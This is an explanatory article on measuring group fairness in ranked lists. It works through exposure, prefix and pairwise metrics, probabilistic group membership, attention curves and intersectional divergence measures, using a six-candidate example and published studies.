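# Measuring group fairness in rankings with uncertain, multiple and continuous protected attributes

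## Fairness metrics for rankings with known groups, 2016 to 2019

Group fairness in ranking concerns whether groups, such as women and men, get a fair share of the good places in an ordered list. Search engines, job sites, universities and lenders rank people, and those near the top get most of the attention. A fairness metric turns the order into a number, so that an auditor can compare lists or ranking systems. The groups come from a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that should not put anyone at a disadvantage.

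The first group fairness metrics for rankings appeared between 2016 and 2019 and assumed that the auditor knows everyone's group. Later metrics for uncertain, multiple or continuous attributes mostly modify the same few formulas.

### Why a ranked list needs its own metrics

Researchers already had fairness definitions for classifiers, systems that sort people into accepted and rejected. The simplest, statistical parity (also called demographic parity), requires the same acceptance rate in every group. A ranking orders people without accepting or rejecting them. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, observed that outcomes in a ranking are only relative. A place in the top 5 is at least as good as a place in the top 10, which is at least as good as a place in the top 20. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), classifier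 definitions carry over imperfectly to software that matches candidates to jobs, because it also returns an ordered shortlist rather than a separate decision on each person.

An auditor could apply the classifier definition to a ranking by picking a cut-off and counting everyone above it as accepted, but this would discard the order above the cut-off. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fair ranking* that users click more on higher-placed items even when the items are equally relevant. A small difference in estimated relevance can therefore become a large difference in attention.

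### Position weight, exposure and target distribution

The running example is six candidates for one job. The inferred probabilities represent the output of a program that guesses each candidate's sex from something like a first name.

| Rank | Position weight | True sex | Inferred probability of being a woman | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | M | 0.1 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.631 | M | 0.4 | 34 |
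| 3 | 0.500 | W | 0.8 | 31 |
| 4 | 0.431 | M | 0.2 | 45 |
| 5 | 0.387 | W | 0.6 | 52 |
| 6 | 0.356 | W | 0.9 | 58 |

The position weight is the share of users' attention that the auditor assumes a place receives. The weights in the table follow the usual formula, 1/log2(rank + 1), which fairness researchers took from discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of search quality. A group's exposure is the sum of the position weights of the places it occupies. The three women hold half the places, but their exposure is 0.500 + 0.387 + 0.356 = 1.243, which is 0.376 of the list's total of 3.305.

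That figure depends on the assumed weights. Some researchers use 1/rank, which falls faster and lowers the women's share to 0.286 for the same ranking. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) use the logarithmic weights but note that a platform can instead use weights estimated from an experiment on its users.

Whether women's share of 0.376 is too low depends on the target distribution, which is the set of group shares that a fair ranking should match. If the target is each group's share of the list, one half each for women and men, women fall short by 0.124. If the target is each group's share of a wider pool of applicants that is one-third women, the same list gives women slightly more than the target. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) treats the target as the point where an auditor's normative assumptions enter. This seems right, since an auditor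 cannot determine by arithmetic whether the proper reference is the shortlist, the applicants or the working population.

### Parity and merit

These metrics don't account for the candidates' relevance. Singh and Joachims imagine three male applicants with relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three female applicants with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, where 0.77 means that 77% of employers would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first, though the women's average relevance is only 0.03 lower. Singh and Joachims put the women's loss of exposure at 30%, but their weights imply a larger loss. Average exposure is 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women, which is 0.32, or 45%, lower.

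A fair list can be defined in two ways here. Parity of representation requires equal average exposure across groups, whatever the relevance scores. The merit-based alternative requires exposure in proportion to relevance, so a group whose average relevance is 4% lower gets about 4% less exposure per person. Singh and Joachims measure departures from the second standard by dividing each group's average exposure by its average relevance, then taking the ratio between the groups. If every relevance score in the example is raised by 0.01, this ratio is 1.75 in the men's favour, where 1 would be fair. The list fails both standards by similar amounts because the gap in relevance is so small.

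Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply the merit standard to individuals, under which the ratio of attention to relevance should be the same for everyone. A single ranking can rarely achieve this, because two equally relevant people cannot share a position and attention falls with rank regardless of who holds each position. They therefore add up each person's attention and relevance over a series of rankings and compare the totals.

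An obvious drawback of parity is that it does not take relevance into account. When Singh and Joachims lower the women's relevance in their example to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 and leave the men's above 0.79, the ranking that best satisfies parity does not change, so roughly every second place goes to someone whom almost no employer wants.

The case for parity is that relevance scores may contain the bias that the audit is looking for. Singh and Joachims note that the women's deficit of 0.03 could come from 3% of employers being biased. Biega and colleagues prefer the merit standard but accept that equal attention is the better goal when an auditor suspects bias in the ranking and cannot confidently correct for it. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) states that demographic parity rests on the assumption that a person's true effort differs from the effort the scores record.

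Merit-based metrics are also harder to use in practice because they need a trustworthy relevance score for everyone. Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for working with parity in *hyperFA\*IR*. Even when the scores are good, their scale can change the result. In *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2022) added a constant to all relevance scores for five queries from a public test collection of Wikipedia articles. The order of the articles stayed the same, but for two of the queries all four merit-based metrics switched from favouring one group to favouring the other.

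Most research on uncertain, multiple and continuous attributes concerns parity, and so do the formulas that follow.

### Three families of parity metrics

*Measuring Group Advantage* (Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner, 2021) sorts parity metrics into three families: those based on the top of the list, those based on exposure and those based on pairs of people.

**Prefix metrics.** A prefix is the top part of a list, such as the first ten places. Yang and Stoyanovich compare the protected group's share of successive prefixes with its share of the whole list, and *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) credits them with what seems to be the first fairness measure to take account of rank. Their main metric is the normalized discounted difference, or rND:

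rND = (1/Z) × Σ (1/log2 i) × | Sᵢ/i − S/N |, summed over i = 10, 20, … N

Sᵢ is the number of protected-group members in the top i places, S is their number in the whole list, and N is the length of the list. The factor 1/log₂ i gives shorter prefixes more weight. Z is the largest value the sum can reach for that N and S, so the result runs from 0 (fair) to 1 (as unfair as possible).

The paper makes "a simplifying assumption" and considers "membership in one protected group at a time". It also assumes that membership is binary, distinguishing minority from majority with no breakdown by ethnicity. It describes this as a reasonable starting point, in line with the literature at the time.

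They tried rND on records of close to 7,000 criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had published. With black defendants as the protected group (51% of the data), ranking by a commercial score for the risk of reoffending gave an rND of 0.44, and ranking by number of prior arrests gave 0.23. With women as the protected group (19%), the values were 0.15 and 0.11. A high place in these rankings is a harm, but rND does not show which group is ranked higher. Because the formula takes an absolute value, rND rises whether the protected group is concentrated at the top or the bottom.

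The choice of prefixes also affects rND, especially in short lists. For the six candidates, prefixes of 3 and 6 give an rND of 0.33, while prefixes of 2, 4 and 6 give 1.00, the worst possible score. With the second set, the woman at rank 3 makes no difference, because the top two places contain no women and the top four contain one, as they would if all three men came first.

**Exposure metrics.** Singh and Joachims compare the average exposure of the two groups. Written as a difference, with v for the position weight, the metric is:

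exposure difference = (1/|W|) × Σ v(rank of each woman) − (1/|M|) × Σ v(rank of each man)

|W| and |M| are the numbers of women and men. Parity is 0, and a negative value means that women are worse off. In the running example the averages are 0.414 and 0.687, so the difference is −0.273. Every place contributes, which removes the problem of choosing prefixes.

Exact parity is often impossible in a single list. The closest that any order of these six people comes is 0.527 for the sex that holds rank 1 and 0.473 for the other, because rank 1 carries so much weight. Singh and Joachims deal with this by defining exposure over a probability distribution of rankings, so a site that shows different orders to different visitors can reach parity on average.

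**Pairwise parity.** The third approach takes every pair made up of one woman and one man and counts how often the woman stands higher:

pairwise share = (number of woman–man pairs with the woman higher) / (|W| × |M|)

Parity is a share of one half, meaning that a member of one group is as likely to rank above a member of the other as below. The six candidates form nine such pairs, and a woman ranks higher in only one of them (rank 3 over rank 4), so the share is 1/9, or 0.11. Kuhlman, VanValkenburg and Rundensteiner (2019) called this count Rank Parity in *FARE*. They also proposed a second count, limited to pairs that a ranking puts in the wrong order compared with a known true ranking. In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), all then at Google, proposed using pairwise comparisons to measure fairness in recommender systems.

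Pairwise parity uses no position weights, so it treats a swap between ranks 2 and 3 the same as one between ranks 4 and 5. Each swap places a woman above one more man, but the first raises women's share of exposure from 0.376 to 0.416, and the second only to 0.389. Ignoring position would be a serious fault where employers read only the first few names, and a lesser one where rank decides funding all the way down the list.

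### How far the three agree

In their 2021 comparison, Kuhlman and colleagues prove that rND, average exposure and pairwise parity all reach their minimum at the same point, so removing bias by one measure removes it by the others. The proof assumes that members of the advantaged group become steadily less likely to appear further down the list. They tested this assumption on weekly rankings of American football quarterbacks by about 90 experts, and the data were compatible with it in 10 of 15 weeks.

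The metric families do differ in how much bias they measure in the same list. When Kuhlman and colleagues placed a protected group making up 20% of the list entirely at the bottom, rND and the exposure metric scored about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the pairwise metric reached its maximum. They recommend the pairwise metric for measuring bias rather than repairing it, especially when the protected group is a small minority.

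Schumacher and colleagues reach a compatible result with a different method. They tested eleven metrics against thirteen desirable properties, using artificial lists of 20 to 500 people with one group entirely on top. For the prefix and exposure metrics, the score of such a list changed with its length and the relative size of the groups. An exposure difference of −0.273 among six candidates therefore cannot be compared with the same figure for a list of 500. Pairwise parity, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, was the only metric whose extreme values did not change. It seems to be the best of the three for comparing lists of different sizes, if the auditor can see the entire list and can accept a metric without position weights.

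The three formulas also don't account for chance. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues argue that an auditor should call a list unfair only when it departs from parity by more than a random draw from the same candidates plausibly would. Three women and three men can be ranked in 20 gender patterns, two of which give women 0.376 of the exposure or less, so a random ordering would produce a result this poor for women one time in ten. With six people, the metric describes the list well enough but is weak evidence about the process that produced it.

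Exposure is also only a proxy for what people want from a ranking. Patro and colleagues point out that employers may discriminate among candidates they have seen equally often, so equal exposure may not lead to equal job offers.

### The same list without clean labels

Each of the three formulas needs a definite label, W or M, for every person. Suppose the auditor has only the inferred probabilities. Rounding them at 0.5 gives M, M, W, M, W, W. These labels happen to be correct, so the women's share of exposure is again 0.376, but the auditor has no way of knowing that they are correct. If the probabilities are accurate and independent of one another, the chance that all six labels are right is only 19%.

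The least certain labels are those of the candidates at ranks 2 and 5, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. If both labels are wrong and the other four are right, which has a probability of 8%, the women are at ranks 2, 3 and 6. Their share of exposure is then 0.450, and they rank higher in four of the nine pairs, which is as close to parity as nine pairs allow. The same data are therefore compatible with both a heavily skewed list and a nearly even one, but rounding the probabilities discards this information. Soft membership, which gives each person a probability for each group, was the first attempt to keep it.

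More groups cause a different kind of trouble, even with every label known. Dividing the candidates by sex and also by age, at 40, gives four intersectional groups, that is, groups defined by two or more attributes together:

| Group | Ranks | Share of places | Share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 40 | 1, 2 | 0.333 | 0.494 |
| Women under 40 | 3 | 0.167 | 0.151 |
| Men over 40 | 4 | 0.167 | 0.130 |
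| Women over 40 | 5, 6 | 0.333 | 0.225 |

The two older women account for nearly all of the women's shortfall, while the younger woman is close to her proportional share. Comparing women with men cannot reveal this. The two-group formulas also do not extend directly to more groups. Four groups have six pairwise differences in average exposure, and an auditor who wants one number needs a rule for combining them. Yang and Stoyanovich partly addressed this with a variant of rND that works for any number of groups. It replaces the difference in shares with a divergence, which measures how far one distribution over groups is from another.

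Pairwise parity is unusable for small groups. The only woman under 40 ranks above the only man over 40. Because their groups form just one pair, the pairwise share between them can only be 0 or 1, and parity requires one half.

Age is continuous, so the auditor has to choose a cutoff to form groups. With a cutoff at 40, the older candidates hold half the places and get 0.355 of the exposure, which is 71% of a proportional share. A cutoff at 33 raises that percentage to 82%, and a cutoff at 50 lowers it to 67%. The cutoff also affects results in real data. In the 2019 study by Kuhlman and colleagues, a ranking of German loan applicants by creditworthiness had a Rank Parity gap of 0.25 between those under 25 and the rest, but a gap of 0.17 when the cutoff was 35.

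Any cutoff also discards most of the information in the ages. With a cutoff at 40, the candidates aged 34 and 45 are in different groups, but those aged 45 and 58 are in the same one. Swapping the 45-year-old at rank 4 with the 58-year-old at rank 6 would therefore leave all three age metrics unchanged.

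## Treating group membership as a probability, 2019

In *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019), Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues, all at Northeastern University, proposed a way to audit a ranked list using probabilities of group membership instead of definite labels. They seem to have been the first to claim that a single metric could handle uncertain membership, several groups and continuous attributes. Their objection to the logarithmic position weights used in most earlier metrics shaped their method as much as the use of probabilities did.

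### The five parts of the framework

An auditor who uses the framework has to supply:

- a distribution over groups for each item, such as 0.8 woman and 0.2 man;
- attention weights, which are position weights scaled to sum to 1;
- a population estimate, which serves as the target distribution;
- a distance between the groups' exposure and that target;
- a threshold above which the distance counts as unfair.

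Group exposure is the weighted sum of the items' distributions:

E(g) = Σ wᵢ × lᵢ(g), summed over all places i

Here wᵢ is the attention weight of place i, and lᵢ(g) is the probability that the item there belongs to group g. If every probability is 0 or 1, the formula gives the ordinary share of exposure.

For the six job candidates, with the logarithmic weights from the earlier table, women's exposure is (1.000 × 0.1 + 0.631 × 0.4 + 0.500 × 0.8 + 0.431 × 0.2 + 0.387 × 0.6 + 0.356 × 0.9) / 3.305 = 0.421. With true labels it was 0.376. The six probabilities average 0.5, which happens to equal the true share of women, so the measured shortfall drops from 0.124 to 0.079. The drop comes mostly from the two men ranked first and second, who count as 0.1 and 0.4 of a woman. Later researchers studied how soft labels tend to hide part of a gap.

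The result is also an average over the possible true labels. If the probabilities are accurate and people's labels are independent of one another, the women's actual exposure has a mean of 0.421 and a standard deviation of 0.17. The shortfall varies less, with a mean of 0.079 and a standard deviation of 0.05, because relabelling a person changes the target as well as the exposure. The framework's output includes neither standard deviation.

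A probability of 0.5 can express doubt about an item's label, but Raj and Ekstrand (2021) point out in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* that it can also represent mixed or partial membership, such as an article about two countries. Sapiezynski and colleagues add a third use for sites that return a different list each time, where the probability is the fraction of runs in which a member of the group held a given position. The formula is the same in all three cases, but only doubt about labels makes the exposure uncertain.

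The same formula works for more groups. Splitting the candidates by age at 40 as well as by inferred sex gives older women an exposure of 0.193 and younger men 0.417, against a target of 0.283 for each. The distance does change, because the auditor now has to compare two lists of four numbers.

### Logarithmic and geometric attention

Sapiezynski and colleagues reject logarithmic weights for two reasons. First, the weights fall so slowly that the last eight places in a list of 100 together receive more attention than the first place. Second, the weights have no adjustable parameter, so the same weights apply whether people are reading a page of web results or a stack of résumés.

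Their replacement is a geometric curve, which describes a reader who stops after each result with the same probability λ:

wᵢ = λ(1 − λ)^(i−1) / (1 − (1 − λ)^n)

The denominator makes the weights of an n-place list sum to 1. A larger λ means a steeper curve. For 100 places, the two kinds of weight distribute attention as follows:

| Attention curve | Rank 1 | Top ten | Last eight |
|---|---|---|---|
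| Logarithmic | 4.8% | 22% | 5.8% |
| Geometric, λ = 0.02 | 2.3% | 21% | 2.7% |
| Geometric, λ = 0.1 | 10% | 65% | under 0.01% |
| Geometric, λ = 0.2 | 20% | 89% | under 0.01% |

The paper cites estimates that the first Google result gets about 30% of clicks and the first page about 90%. Logarithmic weights are far from these figures, while a λ of 0.2 or slightly more is fairly close. But web search is an easy case for the paper's argument. A recruiter may look through dozens of résumés, and the paper allows for this with λ as low as 0.02, which gives the top ten places about the same share as logarithmic weights do. The complaint that logarithmic weights decay too slowly therefore depends on the service, and the complaint that they lack a parameter seems stronger.

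Few auditors know the right λ, because companies seldom share click data, clicks only roughly record what people saw, and eye-tracking results from one site may not apply to another. For recruitment, Spina, Maistro and colleagues (2017) studied the logs of an employment site in *Understanding User Behavior in Job and Talent Search* and concluded that how people search there was still poorly understood.

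A single stopping probability is also a simplification. Sapiezynski and colleagues acknowledge that attention drops sharply at page breaks, and that the last result on a page gets more clicks than the one above it. They describe two other families of curve, the log-series and the truncated Pareto, but use only the geometric curve in their examples.

### The Viable-Λ test

Since the auditor doesn't know how attention falls, Sapiezynski and colleagues ask whether any plausible curve would make the list fair. They call this the Viable-Λ test, where Λ stands for the parameters of the curve. With two groups and a geometric curve, it works like this:

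1. The auditor sets a range of plausible values for λ.
2. For each value in the range, a program computes the weights, the protected group's exposure E and its distance from the population estimate p̂, in standard errors: z = (E − p̂) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).
3. The list passes if z is within the threshold for at least one value of λ. If it is outside for all of them, the list is unfair.

The standard error in step 2 comes from treating the list as a random sample of n people from a much larger pool of relevant candidates. This assumption is generous because a search engine selects people for relevance, not at random. For more than two groups, the paper suggests a chi-squared test instead.

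The range for λ can come from common sense or a small experiment. In the paper's example, 16 users look at 27 results on average, with a standard deviation of 12, which gives a 95% interval of 21 to 33 results. Since the mean of a geometric curve is roughly 1/λ, λ ranges from about 0.03 to 0.048. (The paper gives the upper limit as 0.47, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) A narrower range makes the test better at detecting unfair lists.

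A failure in this test is fairly informative, because the operator cannot blame it on the auditor's choice of λ within the range. A pass is much less informative. If a list favours men when readers stop early and women when they read on, some λ in between gives exact parity, because exposure changes smoothly with λ. The list then passes even if no reader behaves as that value assumes.

For lists of around seven items or fewer, Sapiezynski and colleagues assume that users read everything and give every place the same weight. Exposure then equals the average of the items' probabilities, which is also their usual population estimate, so short lists pass automatically. In the six-candidate example, women's exposure would be 0.5, equal to the target, although the top two candidates are men. Under a geometric curve, it would be 0.465 at λ = 0.1 and 0.300 at λ = 0.5, but both values would still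 pass because one standard error is 0.204 with only six people.

### Résumé search, online dating and political news

Sapiezynski and colleagues tried the framework on data from three services. They present the results as demonstrations and do not claim that any of the services is biased.

**Gender in résumé search.** The first data set came from Le Chen and colleagues, who entered 35 job titles in a résumé search engine for each of 20 US cities. This produced 692 non-empty lists, of which 412 had at least 100 candidates. A program used each candidate's first name to estimate the probability that they were male. Chen and colleagues labeled candidates above 0.8 "male" and those below 0.2 "female", and dropped the 8% in between. Sapiezynski and colleagues kept everyone and used the probabilities directly.

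About 92% of the lists passed at a threshold of one standard error, and all of them passed at two. More of the failing lists were skewed against women than against men. The paper's text gives the shares as 6% and 3% of all lists, while its chart shows 5% and 3%, so about 21 to 25 lists were skewed against women and about 12 against men. In a separate analysis that used one curve at a time, for users who view 10% to 50% of the results, lists under-represented women more often than men at every setting.

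Of the three studies, only this one used uncertain labels. It did not repeat the test with the rounded labels, so it is unknown how much using uncertain labels changed the result.

The second study examined race on a dating site. A script sent the same query from one author's account every 15 minutes for a week and collected 672 lists of 100 profiles, covering 4,407 people. Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, classified 54.7% of the profiles as white, 13.0% as Black, 12.1% as Asian and 1.7% as Indian, and found more than one face in the other 18.4%.

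Black profiles made up 13% of the pool and 16% of the average list. Using the pool as the target, Sapiezynski and colleagues conclude that the site "unequivocally over-represented Black profiles". They are this certain because they based the standard error on all 4,407 profiles, which makes the difference of three percentage points about six standard errors. For a single list of 100, it would be less than one standard error. They suggest that the site may have been compensating for the lower click rates of Black users, so they repeated the analysis with the share actually displayed as the target.

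Most individual lists passed this second version, but the direction of the remaining unfairness varied with the attention curve. With the steepest curves, more lists were unfair to Black users than to others. If users viewed 30% to 45% of the results, more lists gave Black users extra attention. This happened because white profiles held first place in 54% of the lists, against an average share of 48%, while Black profiles appeared more often than expected in the other high places. Combining several lists evened out much of the unfairness, though steeper curves required more lists.

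The study did not test the claim about multiple groups. The paper says that the five categories could go into a chi-squared test, but then merges them into Black and non-Black "to simplify our illustrations". It also did not test uncertain membership, because Face++ returned only the most likely race, without a probability.

**Political lean in web search.** The third data set, from Ronald Robertson and colleagues, contained the first page of Google results for 1,443 queries. Each web domain had a score from −1 to 1, based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared its links on Twitter. Wikipedia scored −0.22 and YouTube 0.13.

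Sapiezynski and colleagues picked the three queries that best showed the effect of attention. Results for "financial regulation" stayed neutral under every attention curve. Results for "obamacare continue" leaned conservative overall because of three strongly conservative sources. But three of the top four results leaned liberal, so a steep curve made the list lean liberal. Nearly all the results for "medicare reform" were liberal, but the first was strongly conservative, so a steep curve made the whole list look conservative.

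The paper demonstrates well how much attention matters, but it does not demonstrate a fairness test for a continuous attribute. It computes the attention-weighted average of the scores and compares it with zero, leaving out the distance step and therefore the threshold. The average can be the same for a page of moderate sources and a page split evenly between the two extremes, and zero is an assumed ideal, unrelated to the sources available for the query.

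The averaging step keeps information that age groups lose. The weighted average age of the six candidates is 38.2, compared with a plain average of 41.5, so younger candidates get more of the attention. Swapping the 45-year-old at rank 4 with the 58-year-old at rank 6, which made no difference with any of the three cutoffs, raises the weighted average to 38.5. Later metrics for continuous attributes mostly measure the correlation between rank and the attribute instead.

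### A target taken from the audited list

The résumé study uses the framework's default population estimate, the unweighted average of the distributions in the audited list. Sapiezynski and colleagues argue that this is often the only option. An auditor can look up the sex ratio of certified nurses in the United States, about 9.5 women to one man, but no published figure exists for Android developers in Greenville, Alabama, with three years' experience.

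However, the test cannot detect exclusion that happened before the list was made. Suppose a search engine displays 100 candidates from a pool of 1,000 that is half women. If it ranks women lower so that only 30 make the list, but spreads those 30 evenly, their exposure and the target are both 0.30, and the list counts as perfectly fair. The paper describes this problem in its limitations, citing the recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after it ranked women lower.

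Its remedy is a preliminary audit of how the company collects and scores candidates. If that audit finds bias, the auditor can call the results unfair without computing anything else. Chen and colleagues had run one such check on résumé sites. They posted pairs of résumés identical except for gender and found each pair in adjacent positions. This is reasonable evidence against direct discrimination in the scoring, but the engine could still give higher scores for something men have more often, such as an unbroken work history.

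As λ approaches zero, all places get the same weight and exposure approaches the average of the list. If that average is also the target, every list passes for a small enough λ, including one with all the men on top, though the paper mentions this only for users who see every result. Whether a list can fail at all therefore depends on the lower limit of the range of λ. The 8% of résumé lists that failed did so only because the search stopped before the curve was nearly flat.

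### Steep weights and effective sample size

Another problem is that the test's standard error uses the full length of the list, as if each of the 100 people contributed equally to the group's exposure. Under a steep curve, most of them contribute almost nothing. The variance of a weighted average of independent labels is p(1 − p) × Σw², so the effective sample size is 1/Σw². This equals n only when all weights are the same.

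The following figures are a new calculation and do not come from the paper. They assume 100 people with definite labels, half of them women, in random order. Since the target comes from the same 100 people, the true standard error of the gap between exposure and target is √(p(1 − p) × (Σw² − 1/n) × n/(n − 1)). The test uses a standard error of 0.050 in every row.

| λ | Effective sample size | True standard error | Random lists outside one standard error of the test | Outside two |
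|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 76 | 0.028 | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 39 | 0.063 | 43% | 12% |
| 0.10 | 19 | 0.104 | 63% | 34% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 0.286 | 90% | 80% |

If the test worked as intended, 32% of random lists would fall outside one standard error and 5% outside two. At λ = 0.5, the outcome depends on about three people, and the test would classify nine out of ten random lists as unfair. An auditor who fixed one steep curve and applied the paper's formula would find bias in almost every list.

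At λ = 0.02 the error goes the other way. Exposure and target are then so similar by construction that a gap of 0.050 is unusual. This matters more for the Viable-Λ test, because a list needs to pass at only one value of λ, and the flattest curve is usually the easiest to pass. If the range in the résumé study went down to 0.02, which is the paper's approximation for viewing half of a 100-person list, then chance alone would cause up to 8% of lists to fail at one standard error and almost none at two. The reported results, 8% and none, are therefore compatible with a search engine that ignores gender, and also with moderate bias that the test is too weak to detect. More lists failed against women than against men, which is better evidence of bias because a wrong standard error affects both directions alike when the groups are of similar size, but the difference is about ten lists.

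An auditor could avoid the problem by using the corrected standard error or by shuffling the list a few thousand times and counting how often a random order gives a larger gap.

### Attention-weighted rank fairness

Later researchers mostly dropped the search over attention curves and the significance threshold, and kept the exposure formula. Raj and Ekstrand gave the remaining metric its name, attention-weighted rank fairness, or AWRF:

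AWRF(L) = Δ(E, p̂)

E is the distribution of exposure over groups in list L, p̂ is the target distribution, and Δ is any distance between the two. In this form, a value of 0 is fair. Sapiezynski and colleagues had designed a test that explicitly allowed for unknown attention and for chance, whereas earlier work gave each list a score. AWRF is again a score, and it is calculated for one assumed attention curve.

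Raj and Ekstrand recommended it for single rankings because it accepts soft membership, more than two groups, and any attention curve or target, but they did not recommend a particular distance. *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness* (2022) also allows probabilities in place of definite labels, for items that have several attribute values and for cases where the group must be estimated.

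The best-known version comes from a public competition for search systems. Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track*, ranked Wikipedia articles for volunteer editors and defined the score as:

AWRF(L) = 1 − JS(E, p̂)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the two distributions' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their midpoint M. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from M is Σ P(g) × log₂(P(g)/M(g)). A score of 1 is now fair and 0 is the worst possible.

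This version no longer takes its target from the audited list, which fixes one weakness of the original framework. The target is now the average of the group distribution among all relevant articles and an outside standard, which is world population for location and equality for gender. Ekstrand and colleagues call this a compromise, since copying Wikipedia's current distribution would reward its existing biases, while strict equality would ignore real differences in relevance. The attention weights are logarithmic, an approach the original framework's designers had rejected. Each weight is 1/log₂ of the rank, with the top two places equal. Articles with no known group do not count towards any group's exposure.

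The divergence keeps scores close to 1 even when exposure is unequal. With logarithmic weights and true labels, the six candidates score 0.989, although women get a quarter less exposure than their share of the list. Putting all three men on top would lower the score only to 0.984. Soft labels raise the score for the original ranking to 0.995. A list of 100 with a minority of ten people at the very bottom scores 0.998, and with the same ten at the very top it scores 0.981, so by this metric the second list is less fair. With a geometric curve at λ = 0.1, the list with the minority at the bottom would score 0.948, so the choice of weights can hide a large disparity.

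Schumacher and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they tested thirteen properties. A list that puts the minority last scores closer to the optimum than one that puts the majority last. They advise caution wherever a small minority already faces discrimination. AWRF had only one of the properties, a fixed range of possible values. The score does not indicate which group is worse off, and moving a member of the protected group up the list can lower it.

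AWRF scores also still depend on how reader attention is modelled. *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (Raj, 2022), a set of slides on a 2022 follow-up study, reported that almost all fair-ranking metrics were sensitive to their parameter settings, but still recommended AWRF for single lists. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (2023) applied AWRF to book recommendations arranged in a grid. Adjusting the attention model for readers who skip rows changed the systems' scores but not their order. Switching between a geometric model and a cascade model, in which attention also depends on the relevance of the items already seen, did change the order.

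Researchers have still used the metric. *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations* (2024) uses it to evaluate gender representation in search results, where documents can belong partly to several groups. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon version to compare AI ranking models that reason before answering with models that don't.

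## Comparing many groups at once, 2019 to 2026

A list can be close to parity between women and men, and between two ethnic groups, while people with certain combinations of sex and ethnicity get far too little exposure. An example is a list of eight candidates in the order MX, WY, WY, MX, MY, WX, WX, MY, where M and W stand for men and women, and X and Y for the two ethnic groups.

| Group | Ranks | Share of places | Share of exposure |
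|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1, 4, 5, 8 | 0.50 | 0.540 |
| Women | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0.50 | 0.460 |
| X | 1, 4, 6, 7 | 0.50 | 0.536 |
| Y | 2, 3, 5, 8 | 0.50 | 0.464 |
| MX | 1, 4 | 0.25 | 0.362 |
| WY | 2, 3 | 0.25 | 0.286 |
| MY | 5, 8 | 0.25 | 0.178 |
| WX | 6, 7 | 0.25 | 0.174 |

With logarithmic weights, each sex and each ethnic group is within 0.04 of half the exposure. But the MY and WX candidates together get 0.352, when their fair share is 0.5. The comparison by sex does not show this because it adds MX to MY and WY to WX, and each sum combines a favoured group with a disfavoured one. The comparison by ethnicity has the same problem. If every combination had exactly its fair share, each sex and each ethnic group would too.

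### Why separate checks fail

*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which a classifier passes all the Black men and white women and none of the Black women or white men, yet the pass rates are equal by sex and by race. Earlier researchers had named this "fairness gerrymandering".

Real data can show a milder form of this. Ghosh and colleagues examined a model that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, and measured how often it predicted failure for people who had passed. This error rate was lower for women (0.6%) than for men (1.7%), but higher for Black women (3.9%) than for white men (1.5%). Across eight combinations of sex and race, it ranged from 0.2% for Asian women to 6.5% for Black men. Rates this low may depend on very few people in the smaller groups, so the exact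 ratio between them is less reliable than the general pattern.

Merging all protected people into one group can hide the underrepresentation of one of the original groups. In *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups*, Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (2022) consider ten loan applicants. The protected groups are young white and older Black applicants, each with a minimum share of 30%. At the significance level they use, each group needs at least one member in the top seven. If an auditor merges the groups and requires a combined share of 60%, a list can pass with older Black applicants at ranks 3, 5 and 7 and the only young white applicant at rank 9.

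Their alternative is a statistical test that keeps the groups separate. It models a fair list as repeated rolls of a die with one side per group, and fails the list if any prefix contains improbably few members of any protected group. Because the test sets only minimum shares, it does not penalise over-representation, unlike most of the metrics below.

An auditor who wants a single score needs a rule for combining the groups' results. Researchers have mainly used an average divergence from a target, a ratio between groups, or a count of pairs.

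### Average divergence from the target

The variant of rND that Yang and Stoyanovich proposed for several groups is called rKL:

rKL = (1/Z) × Σ (1/log₂ i) × D(Pᵢ ‖ Q), summed over the chosen prefixes i

Pᵢ is the set of group shares in the top i places, Q is the set of group shares in the whole list, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Z again scales the result from 0 (fair) to 1. With prefixes of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the example scores 0 by sex and by ethnic group, but 0.58 for their four combinations.

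In 2019, Sahin Cem Geyik and colleagues modified rKL for LinkedIn's search for job candidates. Their version is the normalised discounted KL divergence, or NDKL:

NDKL = Σ D(Pₖ ‖ T) / log₂(k + 1) ÷ Σ 1 / log₂(k + 1), with both sums over every place k

T is a target distribution that the auditor chooses, and the divergence uses natural logarithms. NDKL removes the arbitrary choice of prefixes, but its values are hard to interpret because it also drops Z. The first place can only go to one group, so a list with several groups can never score 0. For four men and four women, the lowest possible NDKL is 0.185. The example has exactly this score by both sex and ethnic group, so no other order would be fairer on either attribute.

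For the four combinations, the example scores 0.672. The fairest order of the same people scores 0.511 and the least fair 0.803, so the list is roughly halfway between the best and the worst, even though its score is over three times the earlier one. An auditor who compares NDKL scores for different numbers of groups should first calculate these limits.

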